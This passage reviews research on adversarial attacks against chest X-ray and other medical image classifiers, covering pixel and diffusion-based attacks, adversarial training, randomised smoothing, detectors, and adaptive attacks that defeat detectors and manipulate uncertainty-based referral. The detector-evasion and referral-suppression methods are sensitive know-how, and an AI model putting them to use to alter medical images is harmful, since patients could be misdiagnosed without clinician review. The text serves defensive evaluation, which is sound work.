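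Their own evaluation covered three collections, seven models and 18 diseases. Because one X-ray can show several diseases, they counted how many of the model's top one or top three findings matched the correct ones. Which model scored highest depended on the measure. On one collection, under white-box attack with a limit of 1/255, a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) got the top finding right 13.8% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a model trained on the Spanish collection PadChest. For the top three findings, the PadChest model scored higher, with 34.9% compared with 21.4%. Scores also depended on the test images. The PadChest model's top-three score was 53.6% on PadChest images but 22.7% on images from a third collection, CheXpert.

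They also argued that confusing two diseases with different treatments does more harm than confusing two with the same treatment. They had no data on treatments, so they designed attacks to make the model diagnose diseases that rarely occur with the patient's real one. Under these attacks, the NIH-trained model's top finding was right only 2.7% of the time. Tests with untargeted attacks may therefore underestimate the damage a determined attacker could do.

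Ghamizi and colleagues show convincingly how much the result depends on the test, but their claim that some models are resilient is weaker. They give no matching figures for unaltered images, so it's unclear how much the attacks reduced accuracy. In one test, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when the attack was allowed to make larger changes. A full-strength attack would never do worse with a larger limit, because it could still use any smaller change. They suggest that the attack had too few steps to search the wider range of changes. If so, the models were more vulnerable than they appeared in the test.

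*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening, avoids some of these problems. It tested six models of several designs, including newer transformer networks, on two sets of X-rays. As in the three-class example, the models had three options, here normal, tuberculosis and COVID-19. On the more balanced set, they correctly classified 94% to 95% of 1,031 unaltered test images. White-box attacks with a limit of 0.02 reduced accuracy to between 0.5% and 53.5%, depending on the model and the attack. Attacks transferred from a substitute model, with a limit of 0.05, reduced it to between 0.1% and 58.5%. In one example, a model classified an X-ray with tuberculosis as normal with 100% confidence.

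All six models clearly failed, but the exact figures should be treated with caution. The transferred attacks were allowed changes two and a half times as large as the white-box attacks, so the study can't show whether the two are equally dangerous at the same size. If the limits refer to a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 shades of grey, which a radiologist might well notice.

Some of the results also look wrong for white-box attacks. For one network, accuracy fell to 0.5% under the single-step attack but only to 21% under projected gradient descent, which repeats the step. According to the study's discussion, repeated steps consistently did more damage. Bortsova and colleagues list this comparison among the standard checks on whether an attack is working properly. The area under the curve was close to 0.5 in most tests, even when the model was right on only one image in a thousand. A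 model that nearly always rejects the right class would normally have a much lower area.

### Attacks that redraw the image

Limiting the change to each pixel simplifies the mathematics, but an image can change in other ways and still look normal. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, guided by a text description. The method adds noise to a compressed version of the patient's X-ray and has the model rebuild it. It uses the classifier's gradient to gradually adjust the model's representation of the text until the classifier gets the rebuilt X-ray wrong. This attack has no fixed η, but the diffusion model tends to produce images that look like real X-rays.

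They tried the attack on three networks, first for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) and then for 15 labels at once. The table gives the area under the curve.

| Task and network | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | Text-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
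| 15 labels, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 labels, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 labels, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The text-guided attack did the most damage in every row, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the pixel attack, projected gradient descent, was probably not at full strength. It left visible traces and still lowered one ResNet's area under the curve only from 0.76 to 0.75, whereas Ma and colleagues brought a ResNet's accuracy to 0% with changes of at most one shade.

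A clinician read 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images the same way as the originals, which is good evidence that the model's answer had changed while the visible signs of disease had not. For the 15-label task, the figure was only 73.8%. In the other quarter of cases, the generator may have added or removed signs of disease, so the model's new answer could be correct for the altered image. Pal and colleagues describe the reading as an initial check that needs more radiologists. They haven't tested whether the images fool other models.

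*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) changed the image even more. It edited the findings in a patient's written report and generated a new X-ray from the edited text. When the new report described the same disease in different terms, seven models gave the wrong answer for 47% of the images on average. When it added a second disease, the failure rate was 88%, but a model had to rank both diseases in its top two to count as correct. These images test whether a model copes with varied signs of disease. They are closer to the fabricated X-rays that radiologists struggle to recognise as fake than to a patient's own X-ray with a small change, and they provide little evidence of how easily someone could alter that X-ray without the change being noticed.

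### Are X-rays easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues argue that medical images are easier to attack than photographs. Their attacks on medical images nearly always succeeded with a limit of 1/255, while attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255. One reason they suggest is that medical images have complex textures that draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease. The more important reason, they suggest, is that developers use very large networks, designed to sort photographs into many categories, for the much simpler task of finding one disease, which makes the loss rise steeply when an image changes slightly. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* reports that on other kinds of scan, attacks with a limit of 0.004, almost exactly one shade, reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% for CT and from 92.4% to 7.65%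 for brain MRI.

The comparison with photographs is unfair, though. The figure of 8/255 is for targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer, often out of a thousand. The medical attacks could succeed by causing any error, and with two classes only one error is possible. The chest X-ray model was also poor. Its accuracy was 94%, but its area under the curve was only 0.61, so it was not much better than chance at ranking a collapsed lung above a normal one.

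There is better evidence that large networks are more vulnerable. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared networks of different sizes that all classified 96% to 97% of unaltered chest X-rays correctly. Under the same white-box attack, a small five-layer network still classified 88.4% correctly, while ResNet-50, a common large network, classified only 0.8% correctly. The small network's result suggests that the X-rays themselves don't explain the large network's failure.

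Bortsova and colleagues object instead that the same η can be invisible in one kind of image and obvious in another. Changes were easiest to see in chest X-rays, where even a limit of 0.01 left a faint visible pattern, and harder to see in photographs of the retina and microscope images of tissue. In their black-box tests, changes became visible before the attacks reached full strength. An attacker may thus be able to fool an X-ray model at a smaller η than a photograph model, but the changes may also become visible at a smaller η.

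A fair test would use the same network, number of classes and kind of attack for both, with changes that are equally hard for people to see. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that large standard networks for reading X-rays are very easy to fool for an attacker who has their parameters. For hospitals that lack the expertise to do more, Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the smallest model that performs well enough.

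## Robustness techniques against an attacker who knows them

A hospital gives up little by choosing a smaller network, but the small network that Rodriguez and colleagues tested still made about three times as many errors under attack as without one. Developers who want more protection can train the model on attacked images, prove that changes below a certain size cannot alter its output, or try to detect altered images before the model processes them. The hardest test for any of these methods is an adaptive attacker, who knows which one is in use and designs the attack to get around it.

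### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause. If θ stands for the parameters, the problem becomes

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max L(x + v, y) over all v with |v_i| ≤ η ]

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, the software attacks the current model, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and then attacks the updated model. Training therefore simulates an attacker with white-box access throughout.

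Pal and colleagues tried a simpler version against their text-guided attack. They generated altered X-rays, added them to the training set with the correct labels, and retrained the classifier. This teaches the classifier to withstand attacks designed for its earlier version, but an attacker who knows the retrained classifier would calculate new changes to use against it.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested full adversarial training on five public medical image datasets. They used η = 4/255 for both training and attack, and tested the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Ordinary models had an accuracy of at most 0.04% under attack. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained models, averaged across classes.

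| Images | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 84% | 74% |
| Microscope images of tissue | 76% | 57% |
| Retinal scans | 73% | 59% |
| CT images of organs | 74% | 68% |
| Breast ultrasound | 75% | 65% |

This is a large improvement, but the models lost 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. On the tissue images, the ordinary model scored 88.6% and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. Training also took about ten times as much computation. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures may not apply to full-size hospital X-rays.

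An experiment by the same group helps to explain the loss. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model mistook it for another class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a radiologist, the images would look unchanged and the labels wrong. Yet a new network trained on them classified 81.6% of genuine chest X-rays correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It could only have learned from faint patterns that a tiny change can switch from one class to another. These patterns evidently carry real information about the diagnosis, which a model loses when it learns to ignore them.

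*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists this as one of the main explanations for the loss of accuracy. Another is that accuracy and robustness conflict for some kinds of data, whatever features the model learns. Extra unlabelled training images reduce the conflict, but researchers haven't eliminated it.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends partly on how many cases an attacker alters. The break-even formula from Raff and colleagues assumes that a robust model does as well under attack as without one, which these models did not. With the measured figures for the tissue images, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if an attacker alters more than about 18% of cases. Even with the smallest loss in the study, 2 points, the break-even share is about 3%. Nobody has evidence of attacks on close to that scale, so the case for adversarial training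 in a hospital depends less on average accuracy than on the extra harm from attacks on selected patients.

Adversarial training can also help with accidental image faults. It raised accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9% on retinal scans with blur, noise or altered contrast. Chest X-rays were the only set that showed no such gain.

Training a model on attacks protects it less as the attacker's changes grow. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a network trained on attacks of several sizes correctly classified 94.2% of small everyday photographs when they were unaltered, 82.6% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, and 48.3% at 8/255. Developers have to decide in advance which sizes matter. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that training medical models against smaller changes improves their accuracy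 on unaltered images but may make them easier to attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a model trained only on changes that stay within a limit for each pixel gains limited protection against changes measured in another way. Developers therefore can't rely on this training to protect a model against a technician's contrast setting or an X-ray redrawn by an image generator.

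### A guarantee from random noise

A model trained with adversarial training may still be vulnerable to a better attack. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a stated size will alter the model's prediction. The method that works best with large networks is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved its exact guarantee.

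The system makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model classifies all the copies, and the system returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. The system will then give the same answer for any altered image, as long as the change is shorter than

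R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image. If the change is small compared with σ, the two sets have nearly the same distribution, so the model's answers can't differ much between them. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a model with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that model, a change of length r lowers the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. Every other model with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any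 network, even against an attacker who knows everything about the system.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies of an X-ray get the answer "bacterial pneumonia". Then

R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58

A change of one shade of grey (1/255) in all 50,176 pixels has length

√50,176 × 1/255 = 224/255 = 0.88

The certificate does not cover a one-shade change to every pixel, even though nobody could see it. It would cover a one-shade change in about 22,000 of the pixels, or a change of 148 shades in a single pixel. A one-shade attack on the whole image might still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. To extend the certificate to this attack, the developer would need the same answer from 99.98% of the copies, or more noise (σ = 0.38) with the same 99% agreement.

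But more noise makes the copies harder to classify. At σ = 0.25, the typical change to a pixel is already 64 shades. When Cohen and colleagues tested this trade-off on ImageNet photographs, the system with σ = 0.25 classified 67% correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 0.50, it classified 57% correctly, and 37% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 1.0. A radius of 1.0 would be enough to cover the one-shade change.

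Certification is also slow, because the system estimates p by counting and needs many copies to show that p is close to 1. If 100 copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 93%, which gives R = 0.38 when σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system then declined to answer in 12% of cases because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause more of these refusals by steering the vote towards a tie. The system would then refer the patient to a clinician, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but could overwhelm a clinic if it happened often.

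Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied the method to models that outline organs and lesions in chest X-rays and other images. They used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before the medical model processed it, so the noise reduces accuracy less.

A certificate has limits that more computation won't remove. It guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. It also doesn't cover changes longer than its radius, even if they look harmless. Brightening a whole X-ray by 5% of the range from black to white is a change of length 11.2, about 19 times the radius in the example.

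The certificate usually covers only the most likely class, but the treatment rule also depends on that class's probability. In the three-class example, an attack might lower the probability of bacterial pneumonia from 60% to 45% while leaving it the most likely class. The certified label would stay the same, but the rule would no longer recommend antibiotics. Because the theorem holds for any function that sorts images into categories, a developer could avoid the problem by smoothing the treatment recommendation instead of the diagnosis.

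In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by confidence and calculate an upper bound on how far each group's stated confidence could drift from its real accuracy under attack. On eight medical tasks, with test images similar to those used for the calculation, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups. It is weaker than Cohen's guarantee because it relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may differ at nearby images. They also tested it only for changes of length 0.1, which on a 224 by 224 image is about a ninth of a shade per pixel.

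### Detectors and input cleaning

Retraining or smoothing a model changes its answers for every patient. Detectors and input cleaning do not change the model. A detector looks for signs that someone has altered the image, and input cleaning filters each image first to try to remove the attacker's changes. Both are easy to add to an existing system, which makes them attractive to hospitals.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector for radiology that needs no training. It adds a little random noise to the image and compares the model's output before and after. The noise should barely affect the output for a genuine image, but in an attacked image it should disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen changes and push the output back towards the right class. If the output moves by more than a set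 threshold, the detector flags the image.

Tests of the detector covered children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, using three networks and four standard attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of the genuine ones. On chest X-rays, it caught between 92.2% and 99.1% of the attacked images, depending on the network.

These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the model had misread from the start. With all 624 chest X-rays in the test set included, detection on one network fell to 86.1%. A failed attack changes no diagnosis, so this drop is a smaller practical problem than false alarms. If an attacker alters one X-ray in 10,000, a detector with this error rate will raise about 300 false alarms for each real attack, and staff will soon learn to ignore the detector.

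"Directional" in the title refers to attacks that push the model towards a particular wrong class. But all the models in the study had two classes, so there was only one wrong class for each input. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska leave models with more classes, such as the three-class example, to future work.

The study's main weakness is that none of its four attacks was designed to evade the detector. The iterative attacks also stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, which left the images just past the decision boundary, where a little noise easily changes the answer back. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska criticise a rival detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks and conclude that nobody can craft one against theirs. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create, but they did not try to create one.

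In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a 2019 detector that added noise to images and measured how the classifier's scores changed. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues designed altered images whose scores changed in the same way as those of ordinary images. The detector caught none of them, and all of them fooled the classifier.

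That test used small photographs and allowed changes of 8/255, about three times the largest change in most of the radiology attacks. A tighter limit gives the attacker fewer ways to alter an image, so the newer detector might do better, but an adaptive test would be needed to show that. The 94.8% measures how well the detector catches attackers who use standard software and don't know about the detector.

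### What the attacker gains from knowing the defence

A detector gives each image a suspicion score D and raises an alarm above a threshold τ. To an attacker who knows this, the detector is one more condition in the optimisation problem:

choose v to make L(x + v, y) as large as possible, with |v_i| ≤ η for every pixel i, and D(x + v) ≤ τ

The new condition rules out some changes that would otherwise work. But the attacker can adjust tens of thousands of pixels, and usually many different changes would fool the model, so ruling out some may not be enough. Cleaning has a similar weakness, because the attacker can treat the filter and the model as a single system and look for changes that still fool the model after filtering.

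In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five published defences for medical images against attackers who knew about them, and all five failed. Two used detectors, one averaged the outputs of several networks, one had a built-in noise remover, and one changed the network's design. The noise remover's developers had claimed protection only against attackers without access to the parameters, but it failed even against attacks designed on substitute models, which don't require that access. Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals secure their computer systems and digitally sign their images instead, although signatures can't reveal changes made before signing.

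Some defences only make the attack harder to calculate. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a model with a useless gradient can seem robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. Rounding inside the network, random steps and very long chains of calculation can all cause it. The harmful changes to the input still exist, and an attacker may find them by approximating the gradient or using a substitute model.

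Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, compressed a model that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells, rounding its parameters so that it would run on cheap devices. Under a one-step attack, the compressed model kept 68% accuracy and the original only 15%. That result alone would suggest that compression is a useful defence, but under a 20-step attack the compressed model's accuracy was 0%.

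Strengthening an attack lowers accuracy much less on a robust model than on one that only appears robust. In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, an adversarially trained network classified 52.2% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 49.1% under a ten-step attack and 45.6% under AutoAttack. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 6.6 percentage points.

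Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking: one-step attacks work better than repeated ones, attackers without access to the model do better than those with it, a larger limit makes the attack less successful, and some attacks fail even with no limit. Two of the chest X-ray studies described earlier show such signs, but their models had no special defence, so the likely cause is a badly tuned attack.

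### A long list of broken defences

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no developers of defences tested them against adaptive attackers in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference for 2018, all of which claimed to resist attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on small photographs with changes of about 8/255.

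Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of 13 newer defences, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. One defence combined adversarial training with a new network component that disrupts gradients. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 0.16%, much lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. They also caution that an idea may still be useful even if one version of it has been broken. For example, they suspect their attack on the noise detector would fail if the classifier behind it were adversarially trained.

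*Medical Aegis* (2021) is a two-part defence for medical images. One part makes the model's internal features harder to manipulate, and the other looks for traces of an attack in them. Its developers tested it against an adaptive attack, which most medical studies had not done, and reported success. There is still reason for caution, because most of the 13 defences had also passed their developers' tests.

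By 2025, adaptive attacks had defeated more than 50 defences from leading conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Researchers responded with public leaderboards that test every model the same way and exclude defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those that rely on randomness. Because a faulty attack can make any model look safe, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attack software by how well it exposes a model's weaknesses.

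Progress has still been slow. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, says this is true even of defences against small changes to images, which it treats as a toy problem, and partly blames careless testing. In October 2026, Fillioux and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks still frequently break defences that have no proof of robustness. Of these, adversarial training has held up best, though it is known to reduce accuracy. Smoothing provides proofs, but the changes they cover are often smaller than an invisible change to a whole X-ray.

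Outsiders found most of these failures because they could examine the defences. Every team in Tramèr's sample had published its code or provided it on request. A company that keeps its X-ray model's defence secret makes an attack harder to prepare, but it also prevents independent researchers from finding flaws before attackers do.

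## Uncertainty estimates against an attacker who knows them

Developers who can't prevent every wrong answer can try to detect when an answer is unreliable. If the uncertainty estimate for a case is too high, the system gives no answer and passes the case to a clinician, which is called referral. But the system calculates the estimate from the same image as the answer, so an attacker who can change the answer by altering the image can usually change the estimate too.

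### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, two X-rays may look alike although one patient has bacterial pneumonia and the other viral, and training on more X-rays would not help the model separate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a model trained on adults has to classify a child's X-ray. More training data can reduce it.

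A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the class probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The imaginary patient with probabilities of 13%, 60% and 27% has an entropy of 0.93, which is close to the maximum.

Comparing several networks' predictions can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which the entropy of a single network's prediction can't do. Suppose two networks each give a patient a 50% chance of bacterial and a 50% chance of viral pneumonia. Their average has an entropy of 0.69, all of it aleatoric because the networks agree. If instead one network gives 100% to bacterial and the other 100% to viral, the average is the same, but each network has zero entropy. The whole 0.69 then comes from their disagreement and is epistemic.

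### Calibration and referral

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 10 points and zero, so the error is 5 points.

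A model's uncertainty can help decide which patients to refer to a doctor only if its wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty than its right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gives every answer with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which patients a doctor should see.

### How systems estimate uncertainty

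The simplest uncertainty estimate is the highest softmax probability. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. It averages their probabilities and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed parameter with a range of plausible values, weighted by how well they fit the training data. The system draws many sets of parameters and compares the answers. Exact calculation is impossible for a neural network. The most accurate approximation, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is practical only up to a few hundred thousand parameters, while X-ray networks usually have millions. Another approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, needs less computation. It runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

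Conformal prediction returns a set of classes rather than a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the right class in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the common "split" version, which works with any trained model. For a 90% guarantee, the developer might set aside 99 labelled X-rays and score each one by subtracting the probability of the right class from 1. The 90th smallest score becomes the limit, and a new patient's set includes every class whose score is within it. If the limit is 0.80, those are the classes with a probability of at least 20%, so the imaginary patient's set is bacterial and viral pneumonia. The system can refer any patient whose set has more than one class.

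If the new patient's case is exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, meaning that the order of the cases makes no difference to the probabilities, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

The 90% is an average over patients. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee that rate exactly for each case from limited data without further assumptions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) gives an example from CT images of organs. A standard method met its overall target but returned more than one class for only 10 of 17,778 images, and just 60% of those sets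 contained the right answer. Ten images are too few for a reliable percentage, but it is more worrying that the method almost never returned more than one class, which is how it indicates uncertainty.

### Referral on chest X-rays

In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) added referral to a standard network and used 122,830 images from public collections. The network looked for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, the dense patches that pneumonia often causes. One version referred an image when its prediction had high entropy, and the other when the margin of error around the predicted probability included 50%.

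The reported average area under the curve rose from 0.79 without referral to 0.81 with the margin-of-error method and 0.83 with entropy. However, the reported figures for the four findings average only 0.79 with the margin-of-error method and 0.80 with entropy, so the real gain may be close to zero. For consolidation, the area fell from 0.87 without referral to 0.81 with the margin-of-error method and 0.77 with entropy.

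The entropy method referred between 0.9% and 46% of images, depending on the collection and the finding. On the X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, it referred 43% of images for consolidation, yet the area under the curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The system also accepted an image if its confidence was high for any one of the four findings. It could therefore fail to refer a patient when its confidence was high that the heart was normal but low about consolidation. The study included no attacked images, so its mixed results apply only to errors made without an attack.

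### The argument that uncertainty protects patients

The argument for using uncertainty as a defence assumes that attacked images look unusual to the model, that unusual images raise its uncertainty, and that the system sends uncertain cases to a doctor. If all three assumptions hold, an attack that changes the diagnosis also alerts the doctor.

There is good evidence that standard attacks produce unusual images. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that classified chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia. Standard attacks pushed the network's internal values to extremes that genuine X-rays rarely produce, and several detectors separated attacked from genuine images almost perfectly.

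But an attacker can avoid leaving this trace. Yao and colleagues modified the attacks to keep the internal values in the normal range, while still changing each pixel by no more than 1/256. One detector, which measured Bayesian uncertainty using dropout, had an area under the curve between 0.95 and 1.00 for three of the four standard attacks. This fell to between 0.07 and 0.26 after the modification. An area below 0.5 means that the detector usually measured less uncertainty for attacked X-rays than for genuine ones. With a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine X-rays, it caught none of the modified attacks. The attacker knew the diagnosis model's parameters but not which detector was in use, so an attacker who could also adapt to the detector would have had an even easier task.

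For the fourth standard attack, projected gradient descent, the detector's area under the curve was only 0.49 even before the modification. This casts doubt on the premise that unusual images raise uncertainty.

Uncertainty estimates may not protect against an attacker who knows them. In the linear model described earlier, for example, confidence depends only on how far the score is from zero. Suppose the system refers a patient whenever its confidence is below 90%. The table shows the same patient, who has pneumonia.

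| Change to every pixel | Score | Answer | Confidence | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.00 | Pneumonia | 88% | Refers |
| 1/255 (one shade) | −1.94 | No pneumonia | 87% | Refers |
| 2/255 (two shades) | −5.87 | No pneumonia | 99.7% | Accepts |

If the attacker can change each pixel by at most one shade, referral works and a doctor sees the patient. A limit of two shades lets the attacker move the score so far past the boundary that the wrong answer looks more certain than the original right one. Changing every pixel by one shade, and about 7% of them by a second, would be enough to bring confidence in the wrong answer to 90%.

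Without the attack, the system would have referred this patient to a doctor, so the two-shade attack both reverses the diagnosis and prevents a doctor from reviewing the case. Uncertainty is highest at the boundary between diagnoses, so a defence based on it mainly catches attackers who stop as soon as the diagnosis changes.

### Attacks that lower uncertainty

Bayesian networks should resist attacks better than a single linear model, since an attacker has to fool many sets of parameters at once. Several research groups had claimed that such networks are inherently robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined four of these claims and found errors in the code behind each. In one case, researchers had reported that a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy under attack. Numerical errors had set many gradients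 to zero, an accidental case of gradient masking. After the errors were corrected, accuracy under attack was 2.2%.

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, but no medical images. They mixed equal numbers of genuine and attacked images, let the system reject the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected every genuine image first 12.5%.

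On small photographs, an attack that first changed the answer and then lowered the uncertainty brought the score to about 20% for all three Bayesian methods tested. An attack aimed only at the answer brought it to between 20% and 23%. The system was mostly rejecting genuine images and keeping attacked ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, scoring 60% on digits but only 41% on clothing, and it is impractical for large X-ray networks. These attacks allowed changes of 8/255 on photographs and more on the other images, so the results don't show how well Bayesian methods would do against a one-shade attack on X-rays.

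An attacker can prevent a referral without changing the model's diagnosis. Suppose the three-class model already mistakes a bacterial pneumonia for viral, with 47% confidence. At that confidence, the system would refer the patient unless an attacker raised the model's confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack on small photographs and reduced uncertainty without reducing accuracy. Ensembles, which many researchers consider the most reliable method, were the least robust. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, the variance between an ensemble's members fell to about a millionth, compared with about a ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. The ensembles had only five members, and the researchers suggest that larger ones might do better but would need more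 computing.

Defenders can also use adversarial methods to estimate uncertainty. Jebril, Pinetz and colleagues (*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, 2026) use a targeted adversarial search to find pixels where a medical model's outline of a structure is fragile. On two public medical datasets, this gave more reliable estimates than other methods. Such estimates help catch errors that no attacker caused, but an estimate can be accurate on unaltered images and still be easy to manipulate.

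### Attacks that raise uncertainty

The opposite attack leaves the model's answers correct but lowers its confidence in them, so that the system refers too many cases to clinicians. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, lowered a network's average confidence on small photographs from 92% to 47% without changing its accuracy of 88%. The attack needed only black-box access and an average of 74 queries per image. With average confidence at 47%, a system that refers every image below 90% confidence would have to refer at least 48% of them, and probably far more.

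Averaging two different networks gave only partial protection, since confidence still fell from 92% to 71% under the same attack. Detectors also did worse, because they rely on signs of a changed answer. A detector that had separated ordinary attacks perfectly had an area under the curve of only 0.71 against this attack. The tests covered everyday objects and traffic signs, but no medical images.

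Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For images with about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, saw the same pattern in a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits. Attacks made the network uncertain about digits more easily than they made it confident about pictures of letters, which were not in its training data. In separate tests on wine data, attackers who didn't know the network's design did almost as well as those who did.

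In the linear model, a patient with clear pneumonia might have a score of +4 and a confidence of 98%. The attacker has to change 46% of the pixels by one shade to trigger a referral. A wrong answer requires an average change of just over one shade per pixel, and a wrong answer confident enough to avoid referral requires about 1.6 shades per pixel.

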